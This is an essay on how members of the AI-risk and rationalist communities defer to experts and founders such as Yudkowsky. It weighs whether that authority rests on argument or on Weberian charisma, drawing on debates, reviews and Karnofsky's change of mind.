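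The equation fails when the listener can't reliably tell a sound argument from a flawed one. Suppose half of all arguments are sound, and a reader accepts all the sound ones and half the flawed ones. An argument the reader accepts then has a two-in-three chance of being sound. If an expert who misses a tenth of flaws independently approves it, the chance rises to 95%. But this approval is only evidence if the expert might have rejected the argument. Authors approve of their own arguments whether they are sound or flawed, so a reader of Yudkowsky's case for doom learns more from Christiano's opinion of it than from Yudkowsky's confidence.

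Yudkowsky acknowledged in the essay that nobody can eliminate authority completely, since a better expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence. In the comments he made an exception to his advice for global warming, because so many observations bear on it that a layman who tries to check them all will do even worse than one who tries to choose an authority. Hanson added that people rarely publish a full technical case, and that the arguments they give are often a small part of what convinced them. In 2024 another reader thought popular cranks succeed because audiences believe they can follow technical arguments when they can't. AI risk is more like global warming than algebra in this respect, because much of the case depends on judgements about systems nobody has built.

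Rice's note *Epistemic deference* suggests a compromise in which the reader picks part of an expert's argument at random and examines it closely. If two of an argument's twenty steps are wrong, a reader who studies five at random, without letting the author choose them, has a 45% chance of finding at least one error.

Two days before the essay on authority, Yudkowsky published *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (Yudkowsky, 2007). It argues that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless its members constantly resist, just as a house warms up in summer when the air conditioner is off. Calling the cause "rationality" doesn't prevent this, and Yudkowsky's example was the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand. He thought people should ask how cultish a group is, and in what respects, instead of whether it is a cult. In science, they could ask how much belief in a result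 comes from the experiment and how much from the author's name. Some journals hide the name from reviewers, but LessWrong readers usually see it before they read the post.

Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* credits Yudkowsky with showing little interest in running a cult. He has stayed out of most community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But the article finds that people drawn in by his essays often want an authority they can trust, and he can't stop them from wanting one by refusing to be it.

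### The modesty dispute

Ten years later, *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gave nearly the opposite advice. It argued that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of one other equally competent person, and much less weight than an expert's.

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After discussing all the evidence, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them, and would say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since the right answer can't depend on which of them one is. Adam's 80% already includes his own reasons, so he isn't throwing them away by moving to 60%, though he may feel that he is. If he moved back towards 80% because the leaves still looked like oak leaves to him, he would be counting the leaves twice.

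When the other person is an expert, Lewis compares the layman's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial. A layman may have good reasons to distrust the experts, such as bias or a poor forecasting record, but Lewis would ask him, "How are you better?" An amateur economist, for example, may be just as biased as the professionals and know less.

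Averaging people's opinions can give the wrong answer, as Lewis conceded in a footnote with an example from Hal Finney. Two people want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads. Each has seen a different coin, which was heads, so each says 50%. When they share their estimates, both can be certain that the answer is yes, because either would have said zero after seeing tails. The average of their estimates is still 50%. Another problem is that most philosophers who study disagreement reject modesty as strong as Lewis's, so if he deferred to them he would have to give it up. He replied that he would be modest about everything except modesty, and admitted that this exception was inelegant.

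Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* came out at about the same time, and its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (Yudkowsky, 2017), explains when he thinks an outsider can reasonably disagree with experts. He would never second-guess the price of Microsoft shares, because anyone who spots a mistake in it can make a fortune by trading on it, which corrects the price. But the governors of the Bank of Japan earn no bonus when the economy grows, and nobody else can profit by correcting their policy, so their mistakes can last. Yudkowsky had read economics bloggers who said the bank was creating too little money, and he confidently agreed with them. He reports that the economy grew by 2.3% when new leadership began creating far more.

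Later in the book, Yudkowsky argues that modesty leads to absurd conclusions. Most people believe in God, so a modest atheist should apparently give God a high probability. Most of those who have believed themselves far more intelligent than any human were psychiatric patients, so a superintelligent AI should apparently conclude that it is one too. Lewis accepted a mild form of the first conclusion. He gave the resurrection of Jesus a probability of 0.5% and theism 10%, after discounting popular belief in God because people mostly acquire it from one another.

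Yudkowsky does defer in some cases. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, the money or effort they can't get back. She understood his reasons and still thought he was wrong. He worked for about two months on a script that failed, and afterwards hesitated to contradict her once she had heard him out. He treats Bostrom similarly. But he rejects a general duty to treat other people as his equals in judgement before he has seen how they perform.

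In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis argued that Yudkowsky's position depends on two claims, that experts are often wrong in ways a sensible outsider could improve on and that the outsider can tell when this is happening. Lewis thought the record counted against the second claim. Yudkowsky had taken the argument about Japan from recognised economists, and by his own account he had also endorsed a mistaken theory of obesity and lost a bet by underestimating progress in AI. Lewis credited the rationalist community with one big success, AI, and little else. He cited its work on decision theory, which he said academics had received coolly at best. (This example is weaker now, because a leading philosophy journal has since published a defence of that work, co-written by Soares.) A defender disagreed with Lewis about the evidence as well as the rule, replying that Yudkowsky's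 circle had a really strong record.

Lewis has the better general argument, since most people who think they have refuted the experts are wrong. But it helps less with AI risk because, as Lewis saw, someone must first decide who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was impossible, but Manhattan Project physicists knew better. Someone who deferred to experts in 2005 would probably have ignored AI risk, the one case in which Lewis thinks the community clearly beat the experts. He recommended treating a good contrarian's claim as worth investigating while still betting on the consensus. Under that policy, someone could have funded Yudkowsky's research early without believing his forecasts.

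Lewis ended by complaining that the EA and rationalist communities were immodest towards outside experts but showed "fawning obeisance to a small set of people" among themselves. He thought they therefore got neither the variety of views that comes from independent thinking nor the accuracy of a broad consensus.

### Reporting two beliefs

Lewis and his critics agreed that people can defer without causing double counting if they report their independent impressions separately from their all-things-considered views. Lewis concluded that people should usually publish their independent impressions and keep their all-things-considered views for private use.

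A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each announcing a weighted average of her own observation and the average of all the guesses so far. Except in very long runs, individual guesses were most accurate when people gave the crowd about 78% of the weight. But if everybody does this, new observations hardly affect the crowd's average. After 100 people, its typical error is still about 40% of one unaided person's, compared with 10% if everyone had announced only what she saw. Deferring therefore improves each person's own guess while making the group's average less accurate. People can avoid this conflict by announcing their observations and keeping their deferential guesses to themselves.

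Clarke's 2022 rule is for people who have no independent impression to report. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers some model answers. Someone might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but don't know whether they accept its assumptions. Others might say that they simply use Cotra's figure because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. The first answer is especially useful because "2030" alone would sound like evidence independent of Cotra's report.

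The rule doesn't account for why someone defers, but Cotton-Barratt distinguishes deferring because another person knows better from deferring because others expect it. A junior employee who plans around her manager's timelines may have no opinion about whether those timelines are right, so a listener should not count her plans as support for them.

Buck Shlegeris urged people in 2020 to build their own models of AI risk, but he has been open about deferring to others. *Epistemic deference* quotes him as saying that he mostly hadn't thought the matter through himself, and that he had made friends with people whose choice of causes he trusted and let them convince him. That answer would satisfy Clarke, but it also shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of belief, since his friends presumably convinced him partly with arguments.

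### Answering a founder point by point

A reader who disagrees with a founder can set out specific points of agreement and disagreement as well as giving a different estimate. In June 2022, soon after Yudkowsky published his list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone, Christiano replied with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that people might not reach a consensus about the danger until it was already serious.

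Yudkowsky stresses that researchers must align a sufficiently dangerous AI on the first try, because a failure would kill them. Christiano accepted this but thought researchers could still learn something important from experiments and failures with weaker systems beforehand. He also rejected Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", in which one group uses a powerful AI to take some drastic step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano expected aligned AI to reduce the danger in less dramatic ways, for example by helping with alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly.

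This kind of reply is more useful than a rival risk estimate. If Yudkowsky says 99% and Christiano says 20%, a reader can only choose one or average them. If she knows they disagree about what weaker systems can teach researchers, she can look at experiments on those systems and change her mind about that point alone. But Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so a newcomer who accepted them all because he is a respected researcher would just be deferring to him instead of Yudkowsky.

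### When a group's agreement deserves extra weight

Nobody can form an independent view on everything that matters to a decision. Someone choosing a career in AI safety may need views on computer chips, Chinese politics, pandemics and the philosophy of mind, and must take most of them from other people. On Lewis's view, she should defer to the experts on each subject. Philip Trammell, an economist involved in effective altruism, asked whether she could ever be justified in giving her own community's opinion more weight than an outsider would.

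He started from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people have the same prior (the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence), and both know that they reason perfectly, know that the other knows it, and so on. Then they can't openly disagree, meaning that they can't both keep their estimates when each knows that the other's is higher or lower. This holds even if one has far more evidence, because the other will take that into account. So if two people go on disagreeing openly, the cause can't only be that one is better informed. They must have different priors, or doubt each other's priors or reasoning.

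This rules out a common defence of the founders. People sometimes dismiss Mark Zuckerberg's doubts about AI risk because Yudkowsky has studied the subject for much longer. But Zuckerberg can see that Yudkowsky has studied it and still isn't convinced, which is also evidence. Similarly, Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism better than anyone, but most outsiders wouldn't adopt the religion for that reason.

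Trammell nevertheless found a case in which a member of the community should trust it more than outsiders do. Suppose half the population are sceptics, who initially assign a claim a 33% probability, and half are enthusiasts, who initially assign it 50%. A researcher investigates the claim. There is a 10% chance that her results will justify raising anyone's probability by 17 percentage points, a 10% chance they will justify lowering it by the same amount, and an 80% chance they will justify no change. She then announces that her probability is 50%.

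An outsider can't tell whether she is a sceptic with encouraging results or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second case is eight times as likely, so a sceptical outsider should move only from 33% to 35%. A sceptical colleague who remembers that she used to be a sceptic knows that her results were encouraging, so he should move from 33% to 50%. A colleague who remembers that she was always an enthusiast shouldn't move at all. Both the outsider and the colleague are being as modest as they can, but the colleague knows more about where her opinion came from.

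Trammell's rule is therefore that someone who knows a community's history should move towards its unusual beliefs if they arose from research more than outsiders would guess, and away from them if the community held them from the start. So it matters whether people came to fear AI after joining the movement or joined because they already feared it.

The rule can also be applied to individual founders. Karnofsky publicly dismissed the danger before he came to accept it, so his worry is better evidence than the same worry in someone who always had it. Yudkowsky's record is mixed. In 1999 he already expected technology to threaten humanity's survival, which makes his present pessimism less informative. But at the time he regarded superintelligence as the solution, so his later fear of it was a real change of mind.

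One reader objected that a group's unusual starting beliefs shouldn't count against it if those beliefs have since proved right. Effective altruists have long taken science-fiction possibilities seriously, and some of them are now happening. Trammell answered that outsiders can see this record too, so an insider who gives it more weight than they do needs to explain what he knows that they don't. He accepted that the rule would be hard to apply. Members would have to judge how their own community formed its beliefs, and most communities probably think they did so by careful study. Trammell advised anyone who ended up agreeing with the community on most controversial questions to be more suspicious.

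### Forming a view in 2026

In 2026 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that people should give almost no weight to superforecasters' opinions on AI. He would defer to people with a good record on the exact subject, or to members of a profession that reliably weeds out those who are wrong, as mathematics does. He would also defer to someone whose arguments had repeatedly proved correct when he could check them, or to someone honest and much smarter than himself. He thought superforecasters met none of these conditions on AI, where they had consistently underestimated progress on tests of ability.

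Larsen also wanted people to defer less in general and to give their own views, even if this made what they said less accurate on average. He thought a group has fewer new ideas when everyone keeps adjusting their views to match everyone else's. He added that people who adopt a belief from someone else usually hold a vaguer version of it than the person who thought of it, and are less able to justify it.

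A critic replied that Larsen was using his own views about AI to decide whose views to trust. Larsen agreed, but didn't think this made the argument circular, since hearing someone argue well is a legitimate reason to trust them. The critic also thought people were too quick to conclude that if nobody is an expert, their own opinion deserves more weight. The critic suggested arguing from one's own view but acting partly on other people's, which is the same distinction Lewis made.

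Larsen's conditions are hard for the founders to meet too. Yudkowsky's forecasting record on AI is short and mixed, and AI safety has no procedure like mathematical proof for catching mistakes. A reader who has found him right on the points she could check may still trust him on others for that reason, but this condition applies only if she has examined some of his arguments herself.

A LessWrong post from March 2026 addresses people who doubt that it is worth trying to form their own view of timelines. Its author had felt that Kokotajlo and Cotra were cleverer, had spent thousands more hours on the subject, and must already have thought of anything a beginner could raise. Unable to judge between such people either, the author half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. This has some merit as a policy for a whole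 community because it would spread people's plans over several forecasts, but each person would be adopting a date without knowing which events should change it.

The author came to think that this reasoning was mostly a way to feel rigorous and humble while avoiding the subject. Forming a view required understanding why the forecasters believed what they did, not learning machine learning from scratch or ignoring every existing forecast. Alignment researchers need that understanding anyway to choose useful work. The author still recommends deferring, as long as people choose their sources deliberately and study the arguments. This standard is more realistic than complete independence, and the author doesn't claim that a beginner will forecast better than Kokotajlo.

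### Do people follow the norms?

The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and much of it is discouraging. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* had spent a year trying to learn whom people deferred to, but people seldom volunteered this and didn't answer when asked. A student who had helped run a training programme for alignment researchers admitted on the EA Forum to copying every opinion about which research was promising from one circle in Berkeley. The student wondered whether even staff at Open Philanthropy assumed that Karnofsky had worked out the big questions when nobody had. In reply, someone working on biological risks said that people there admitted they could be completely wrong about large strategic questions.

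There is better evidence that people know the norms. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reported that MIRI's staff often distinguished a person's own model from their overall belief, and that Soares did so a lot. Another said they often gave a number for each, with a long explanation because neither had a familiar name. A third said they rarely saw anyone outside the rationalist and EA communities try to separate the two. These reports come from people interested enough to discuss the subject, so they probably overstate how common the practice is.

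An experiment would avoid some of the overclaiming that Clarke suspected among the survey's respondents. One commenter on Clarke's post proposed asking people for their probability of some claim about AI, showing them an expert's or a layman's estimate, and then asking again. Researchers could also give two groups the same unfamiliar argument, with Yudkowsky's name on one copy and a stranger's on the other. If readers let argument screen off authority, those able to follow the argument should find it about equally convincing under either name.

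## Testing for charismatic authority

People say they defer to Yudkowsky, but that does not show whether his authority rests on argument or on charisma. Weber's account suggests some cases where the two should have different effects.

### What each reading predicts

Charisma in Weber's sense depends on the followers' recognition, as *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) also stresses. How people treat Yudkowsky's mistakes, critics and writings therefore matters more than how captivating he is in person. The two readings of the field lead to different expectations on six points.

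| Point | If authority rests on argument | If authority rests on charisma |
|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions | Trust falls on the questions they bear on | Followers excuse them for a time, then lose faith in the leader altogether |
| The leader's word | It adds little once people know his reasons | It moves people even without new reasons |
| Other subjects | Trust stays where he has shown ability | Trust spreads to whatever he talks about |
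| Open dissent | Members think critics mistaken | Members think critics disloyal |
| Converts | Evidence or argument wins them over | The leader or his circle wins them over |
| Founding texts | Readers check them and drop what fails | Readers interpret them and cite them to settle disputes |

If a founder's authority has already become routine, one would expect people to defer to a funder, an office or an established text instead, perhaps even against the founder's wishes.

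### Failed predictions

Audits alone can't decide between the readings, because a leader who keeps getting things wrong loses followers under both. Suppose that leaders with several bad failures lose standing 70% of the time if their authority rests on argument and 60% of the time if it rests on charisma. Seeing one lose standing then favours argument by only 7 to 6. The way he loses it is more informative. If people confine their distrust to the relevant questions 60% of the time in the first case and 15% of the time in the second, seeing them do so favours argument by 4 to 1. (The figures are invented.)

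People have responded to at least one of Yudkowsky's failures in this limited way. He once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's in almost no time, but AI systems have spent years in between. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who called the prediction understandable but "quite wrong". Ladish inferred that AI systems that aren't vastly superhuman might help with alignment research, and that this makes survival somewhat more likely. He still defended Yudkowsky's book against a critic. Mowshowitz was more forgiving and thought the prediction was more right than wrong, because the gap would last years rather than decades.

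Other evidence suggests that Yudkowsky's standing has never depended much on his forecasts. In October 2025 Cade Metz, a New York Times journalist who was writing a book about the rationalists, met three people with long experience of them: Zack Davis, the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, and Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute. In the transcript that Davis published, Vassar compared Yudkowsky with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He thought that Kurzweil's implausible-sounding predictions had come true but that people now heard little of him, while Yudkowsky's reputation had risen much faster without a similar record. Vassar's explanation was that people are rewarded more for warning of doom than for being right.

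Davis had given Metz a different explanation a few weeks earlier. He doubted that Yudkowsky was much more charismatic than Kurzweil. He thought technically trained readers had found Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning credible, whereas Kurzweil's visions of immortality reminded them of religion. If Davis is right, a person can gain standing through his arguments even if his forecasts contribute little to it. Vassar's comparison would then show that the field rewards something other than accuracy, but not that it rewards charisma.

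Yudkowsky also fits badly with Weber's idea of proof, which requires success that benefits the followers. In 2022 he announced that his institute had failed at its main task. That might have ruined a general or a miracle-worker, but someone who predicts disaster can keep his followers for a long time without success. Yudkowsky was known for foreseeing the danger, and his failure to avert it was a reason to think it was as great as he had said.

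A clearer test may come if today's language models stall. Davis told Metz that the movement could then lose a lot of credibility, "justifiably", for crying wolf, even if the danger were still real but further off. A commenter on the transcript who publicly expects long timelines wasn't sure credibility works like that, since it doesn't seem to in many other fields. So far, people have adjusted their trust in Yudkowsky on particular points, as the argument reading predicts, but his general reputation has followed his record too loosely to support either reading.

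### The leader's word

Garfinkel's main evidence that people give Yudkowsky's word extra weight was the reaction to "Death with Dignity". An earlier case comes from LessWrong, a forum whose rules banned discussion of existential risk when it opened. Many members took up the subject after the ban ended, and Metz asked whether this was because they were already following Yudkowsky. Davis and Taylor both thought so.

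Taylor thought Yudkowsky's strategy was sensible. Yudkowsky kept meeting people who made elementary mistakes about AI, so he set out to teach them to reason better, expecting that they would then agree with him. Keeping AI off the forum at first made this look less like propaganda. Vassar complained that Metz had reversed cause and effect, because the people who gathered around the essays had already been thinking about AI. Taylor also noted that a standard AI textbook teaches much of the same theory of probability and rational choice, so people interested in AI are often interested in that theory, and vice versa. The members' agreement could have come from deference, better reasoning, or the kind of person the essays attracted, and the history alone isn't enough to tell which.

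Vassar and Davis then nearly agreed on an answer. Vassar said Yudkowsky had won deference only "by making arguments that people could check". Davis replied, "Well, not these days", and Vassar conceded that the deference now came from the momentum of those earlier arguments.

This kind of momentum is reasonable for readers who have checked many of Yudkowsky's arguments and found most of them sound, but a newcomer who has checked none is relying only on Yudkowsky's reputation. As a community grows, such newcomers may outnumber the readers who have checked, even if nobody changes their mind. Davis disagrees with Yudkowsky about a lot, but still believes in the danger because he can check that part of Yudkowsky's argument.

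Prominent endorsements help spread deference among people who haven't checked the arguments. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange in which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute, quoted Moshe Looks, a Google researcher. Looks had told AI developers at an Oxford conference that they really should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right". Looks was presumably giving his own judgement of Yudkowsky's arguments, but his audience heard a recommendation of Yudkowsky himself.

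Not all support for a leader is deference. Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz recommended Yudkowsky's 2025 book to the general public, though they were much less certain than he is of its main claim. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier wrote that people were naturally tempted to do this because they thought anything that draws attention to AI risk must be good. Such endorsements can still mislead, because outsiders who see many respected people recommending a book tend to assume those people believe it.

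Yudkowsky's opinions probably persuade people more than his reasons alone would, especially those who entered the field after he became famous. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and the accounts cited here come from people describing other people's motives.

### Trust beyond his subject

Yudkowsky has written about subjects from quantum mechanics to the Bank of Japan, so his readers have had many chances to trust him outside his field. They did not trust him on how to run organisations, and he did not ask them to. In the 2012 comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's critique of what is now MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't had the ability to run the institute "and knew this". The people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either.

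The institute had by then given the job to Luke Muehlhauser, who had no management experience and had been hired as a research fellow only in September 2011. He read what experts advised, asked people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. When he called the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. In the same thread, somebody at the institute also wondered how much Yudkowsky's opinion on organisational matters was worth compared with that of Louie Helm, its director of development. I would not expect disciples of a charismatic leader to ask this, at least in public.

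The response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows a similar limit. Its first two parts argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and its third proposes what governments should do. Collier writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. Shlegeris called the first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but would tell people to skip the third. Taylor thought parts of the third read like propaganda. Both accepted much of what Yudkowsky says about AI without also adopting his politics.

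Taylor also gave evidence for charismatic authority. She remembered people around 2016 and 2017 speaking of a special mission to save the world that required high dedication and even modifying their own minds. Either Salamon or Soares, she couldn't recall which, told her that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally. That claim comes closer to Weber's "specifically exceptional powers" than anything else people have reported about him. But the evidence is one person's memory of a private remark from about ten years earlier, and the speaker may have meant only that very few people were then working on the problem. Taylor thought that such beliefs had since become less common.

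The leaders whose authority spread into followers' private lives were usually people other than the field's founding figures. Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with its most troubled offshoots for Asterisk in August 2025. One of these groups was Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose members shared a philosophy based partly on a role-playing game. The camp's leader supposedly understood this philosophy best, which gave him a great deal of control over them. He convinced some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that curing him was therefore the best use of their time and money.

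This closely resembles Weber's pure type of charismatic authority. The followers recognised a gift in one man and provided for him, although he could put off proving it indefinitely. Leverage Research, another of the groups, had no such figure. Brennan's interviewees from Leverage didn't blame any single wrongdoer. They said some of its research teams stayed fairly normal, while members of others made each other miserable.

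Brennan attributes part of the trouble to Yudkowsky's essays. They seem to promise an art of thinking that will make the reader brilliant, successful and one of the few people who shape humanity's future, and several interviewees called them the raw material for a cult. But Brennan observes that Yudkowsky discourages social isolation and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Taylor told Brennan that some rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". A reader who has learned to distrust experts, and then finds that she can't do better alone, may look for someone who can. So Yudkowsky may have prepared people to accept charismatic authority, even though he holds rather little of it over them himself.

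### Open dissent from the book

When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, people who shared their fear of AI criticised it at once and under their own names. These critics had many reasons to keep quiet about its faults, including that the book was the movement's best chance of reaching the public.

The responses Mowshowitz collected to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* range from broad agreement to strong criticism. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, agreed with about 90% of the book. Peter Wildeford found its central claims overconfident, but called it "a much-needed missing piece". MacAskill wrote a negative review that described its comparisons between AI training and evolution as quite bad. Mowshowitz himself praised the book highly, but called its authors overconfident and declined to endorse their main demand. A lesser-known reader began his *Review of If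 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the EA Forum by explaining that he had been excited to read the book because Yudkowsky had founded AI safety and worked in it for over twenty years. Despite his trust in Yudkowsky, he was disappointed, because he had expected a clear account of how modern AI works and why it is dangerous.

Collier's review was among the harshest. She objected that the book's argument depends on AI leaping suddenly from subhuman to superhuman ability, yet the book hardly argues for such a leap. Without it, she wrote, people would have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of the review by denying that his case depends on a fast takeoff, and Collier printed his denial but disagreed with it.

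Some of the critics drew sharp criticism in return, but the complaints were about accuracy. Bensinger, of MIRI, rated Collier's review among the lowest in quality. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a fellow rationalist welcomed "nerds from across the internet" attacking the book's details, but found her review disappointing. Ladish said she hadn't described the authors' view in a way they would recognise. Collier replied in the comments and stood by her argument.

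Other responses came closer to demanding loyalty. The writer Aella compared the reviewers to scientists who respond to a colleague's warning of an approaching asteroid by writing essays on how he has its speed wrong by 20%. She would have felt better if more of them had started by saying that they too were very worried. When the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who also sits on a trust that oversees Anthropic, criticised the book on Twitter, Mowshowitz called his arguments poor and his conduct unbecoming, and said he could no longer consider him a meaningful voice for existential risk on that trust. Critics can therefore lose standing, but in both cases they were faulted for failing the cause, and Aella wanted reviewers to declare their fear of AI rather than their respect for Yudkowsky.

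Karnofsky's 2012 critique got an even warmer reception than the book's critics did. It became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum entry *Holden Karnofsky*. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. One commenter said the institute desperately needed to hire someone like Karnofsky.

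People who had supported Davis's writing criticised him for talking to Metz at all, because they regarded Metz as an enemy of the community. Metz told the group that so many people's refusal to speak to him was "cult-like behavior". Vassar disagreed, saying they were reacting to hostile journalism. A group can tolerate a lot of argument among its members and still punish members who take it to outsiders. But companies and political parties do this too, so it is weak evidence of charismatic authority.

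### "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had a very different experience of dissent. In December 2021 they published a paper on the study of existential risk that criticised leading thinkers for what it called their "techno-utopian approach". Cremer's accompanying forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), describes it as the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. More than twenty people reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and the published version was the twenty-eighth. Cremer reports that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors because of the disputes.

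Many of the reviewers judged the paper by its arguments and improved it. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, and Cremer says they did so largely because they feared offending important funders. They privately warned Cremer and her co-author that anyone who criticised central figures in effective altruism might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Several people thanked the two for saying what they didn't dare to say themselves. Cremer didn't know whether these fears were justified, but argued that a field isn't free if people have them.

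The funders replied in the thread. MacAskill apologised for what the authors had been through and offered to help fund serious criticism of the movement's ideas. One grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against them in his decisions, another said that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds said it was interested in paying for critiques. These promises had some value because the people who made them controlled the money and could later be held to them, but they could do little for someone who had already dropped a paper after a private warning.

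A commenter who thought the paper poorly argued asked three fair questions: what it meant that people had "tried to prevent" publication, whether any threat to funding was real, and whether any of the scholars the paper criticised had retaliated. Cremer's post reports no retaliation by them. The same commenter argued that funders should eventually stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, and sooner if the arguments are harmful. Others found this alarming, since a funder is a poor judge of arguments against it.

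The reviewers feared for grants, and they were afraid of funders and the scholars closest to those funders. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the episode as evidence about Yudkowsky. In Weber's terms, this looks more like routinized authority than charisma, because people in an established profession have careers to protect and disciples who live on gifts do not. Funders can also narrow opinion without threatening anyone, by finding the work they agree with more convincing.

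The two cases also differ in who was dissenting. MacAskill, Shlegeris and Mowshowitz had secure reputations by 2025, while Cremer describes herself and Kemp as early-career researchers. Members can clearly contradict Yudkowsky in public with few consequences, but it is much less certain that a junior researcher can do the same to people who may fund her next job, and nobody hears from the authors who gave up after a warning.

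### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky is the field's best-documented convert. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, he already believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", and he thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject. He rejected only the idea that giving money to Yudkowsky's institute would do much good. The usual account, in which he dismissed the danger in 2012 and accepted it later, is therefore too simple.

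Karnofsky's (2012) critique of the institute centred on an argument about AI. The institute hoped to design a superintelligence with safe goals. Karnofsky thought that switching it on would end in disaster more than 90% of the time, even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the design. He wanted programmers to build "tools" instead of "agents". Google Maps is a tool because it shows the driver the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky also thought the institute was badly run, and suspected that donors would serve its mission better by withholding money.

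Four years later, he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* what had changed. His earlier scepticism had itself rested on deference. He had felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas and had assumed that such an important subject must have real experts somewhere. If those experts didn't endorse the institute, he reasoned, they probably had strong counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish. He guessed that one of these counterarguments was the difference between tools and agents.

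In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues had no particular reasons for dismissing the danger and were mostly uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real, and none of the critics Karnofsky read made his argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that no established field could claim to be "the locus of relevant expertise".

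Some of the change did come from the arguments themselves. Karnofsky learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, and came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. He had also counted on people being able to see how a system reaches its answers to keep it safe, and deep learning made that harder. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Karnofsky rated his social circle a relatively minor factor, though people are not very good at judging how much their friends influence them.

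If Yudkowsky had won Karnofsky over by force of personality, it should have happened sooner. Karnofsky had known members of Yudkowsky's circle since 2007, enjoyed their company and liked their style of argument, but he held out for years. He even saw his liking for them as a possible weakness in himself. He changed his mind when people outside the circle failed to produce the objections he had expected. Their failure was evidence, but mostly about other people's opinions, so his all-things-considered view probably moved further than his independent impression.

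Much the same arguments had gone nearly unnoticed when they came from Yudkowsky's institute, but succeeded when Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, published them. Bostrom's more careful writing may explain some of this, but an academic position seems to have counted for much more among AI researchers in 2014 than any gift that Yudkowsky's readers saw in him. Vassar similarly told Metz that Bostrom had tried to win people over through legitimacy, while Yudkowsky told them that they didn't need it.

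After he changed his mind, Karnofsky became more willing to defer. He resolved to give more weight to arguments that the relevant people in effective altruism took seriously, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about AI risk than Bostrom and the staff of Yudkowsky's institute. In the same year he made AI a major priority for Open Philanthropy. Evidence and argument persuaded him mainly, rather than charisma, but his experience can't show how most people came to worry about AI, and few of them have described theirs so fully.

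### Canonical texts

The Sequences, the essays Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, are considerably longer than the Bible. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* estimates their length at 1.2 to 1.4 million words. Metz remarked that people argue about what the essays mean, and Davis conceded that when a group debates the meaning of its canonical text, "that part is religion-like".

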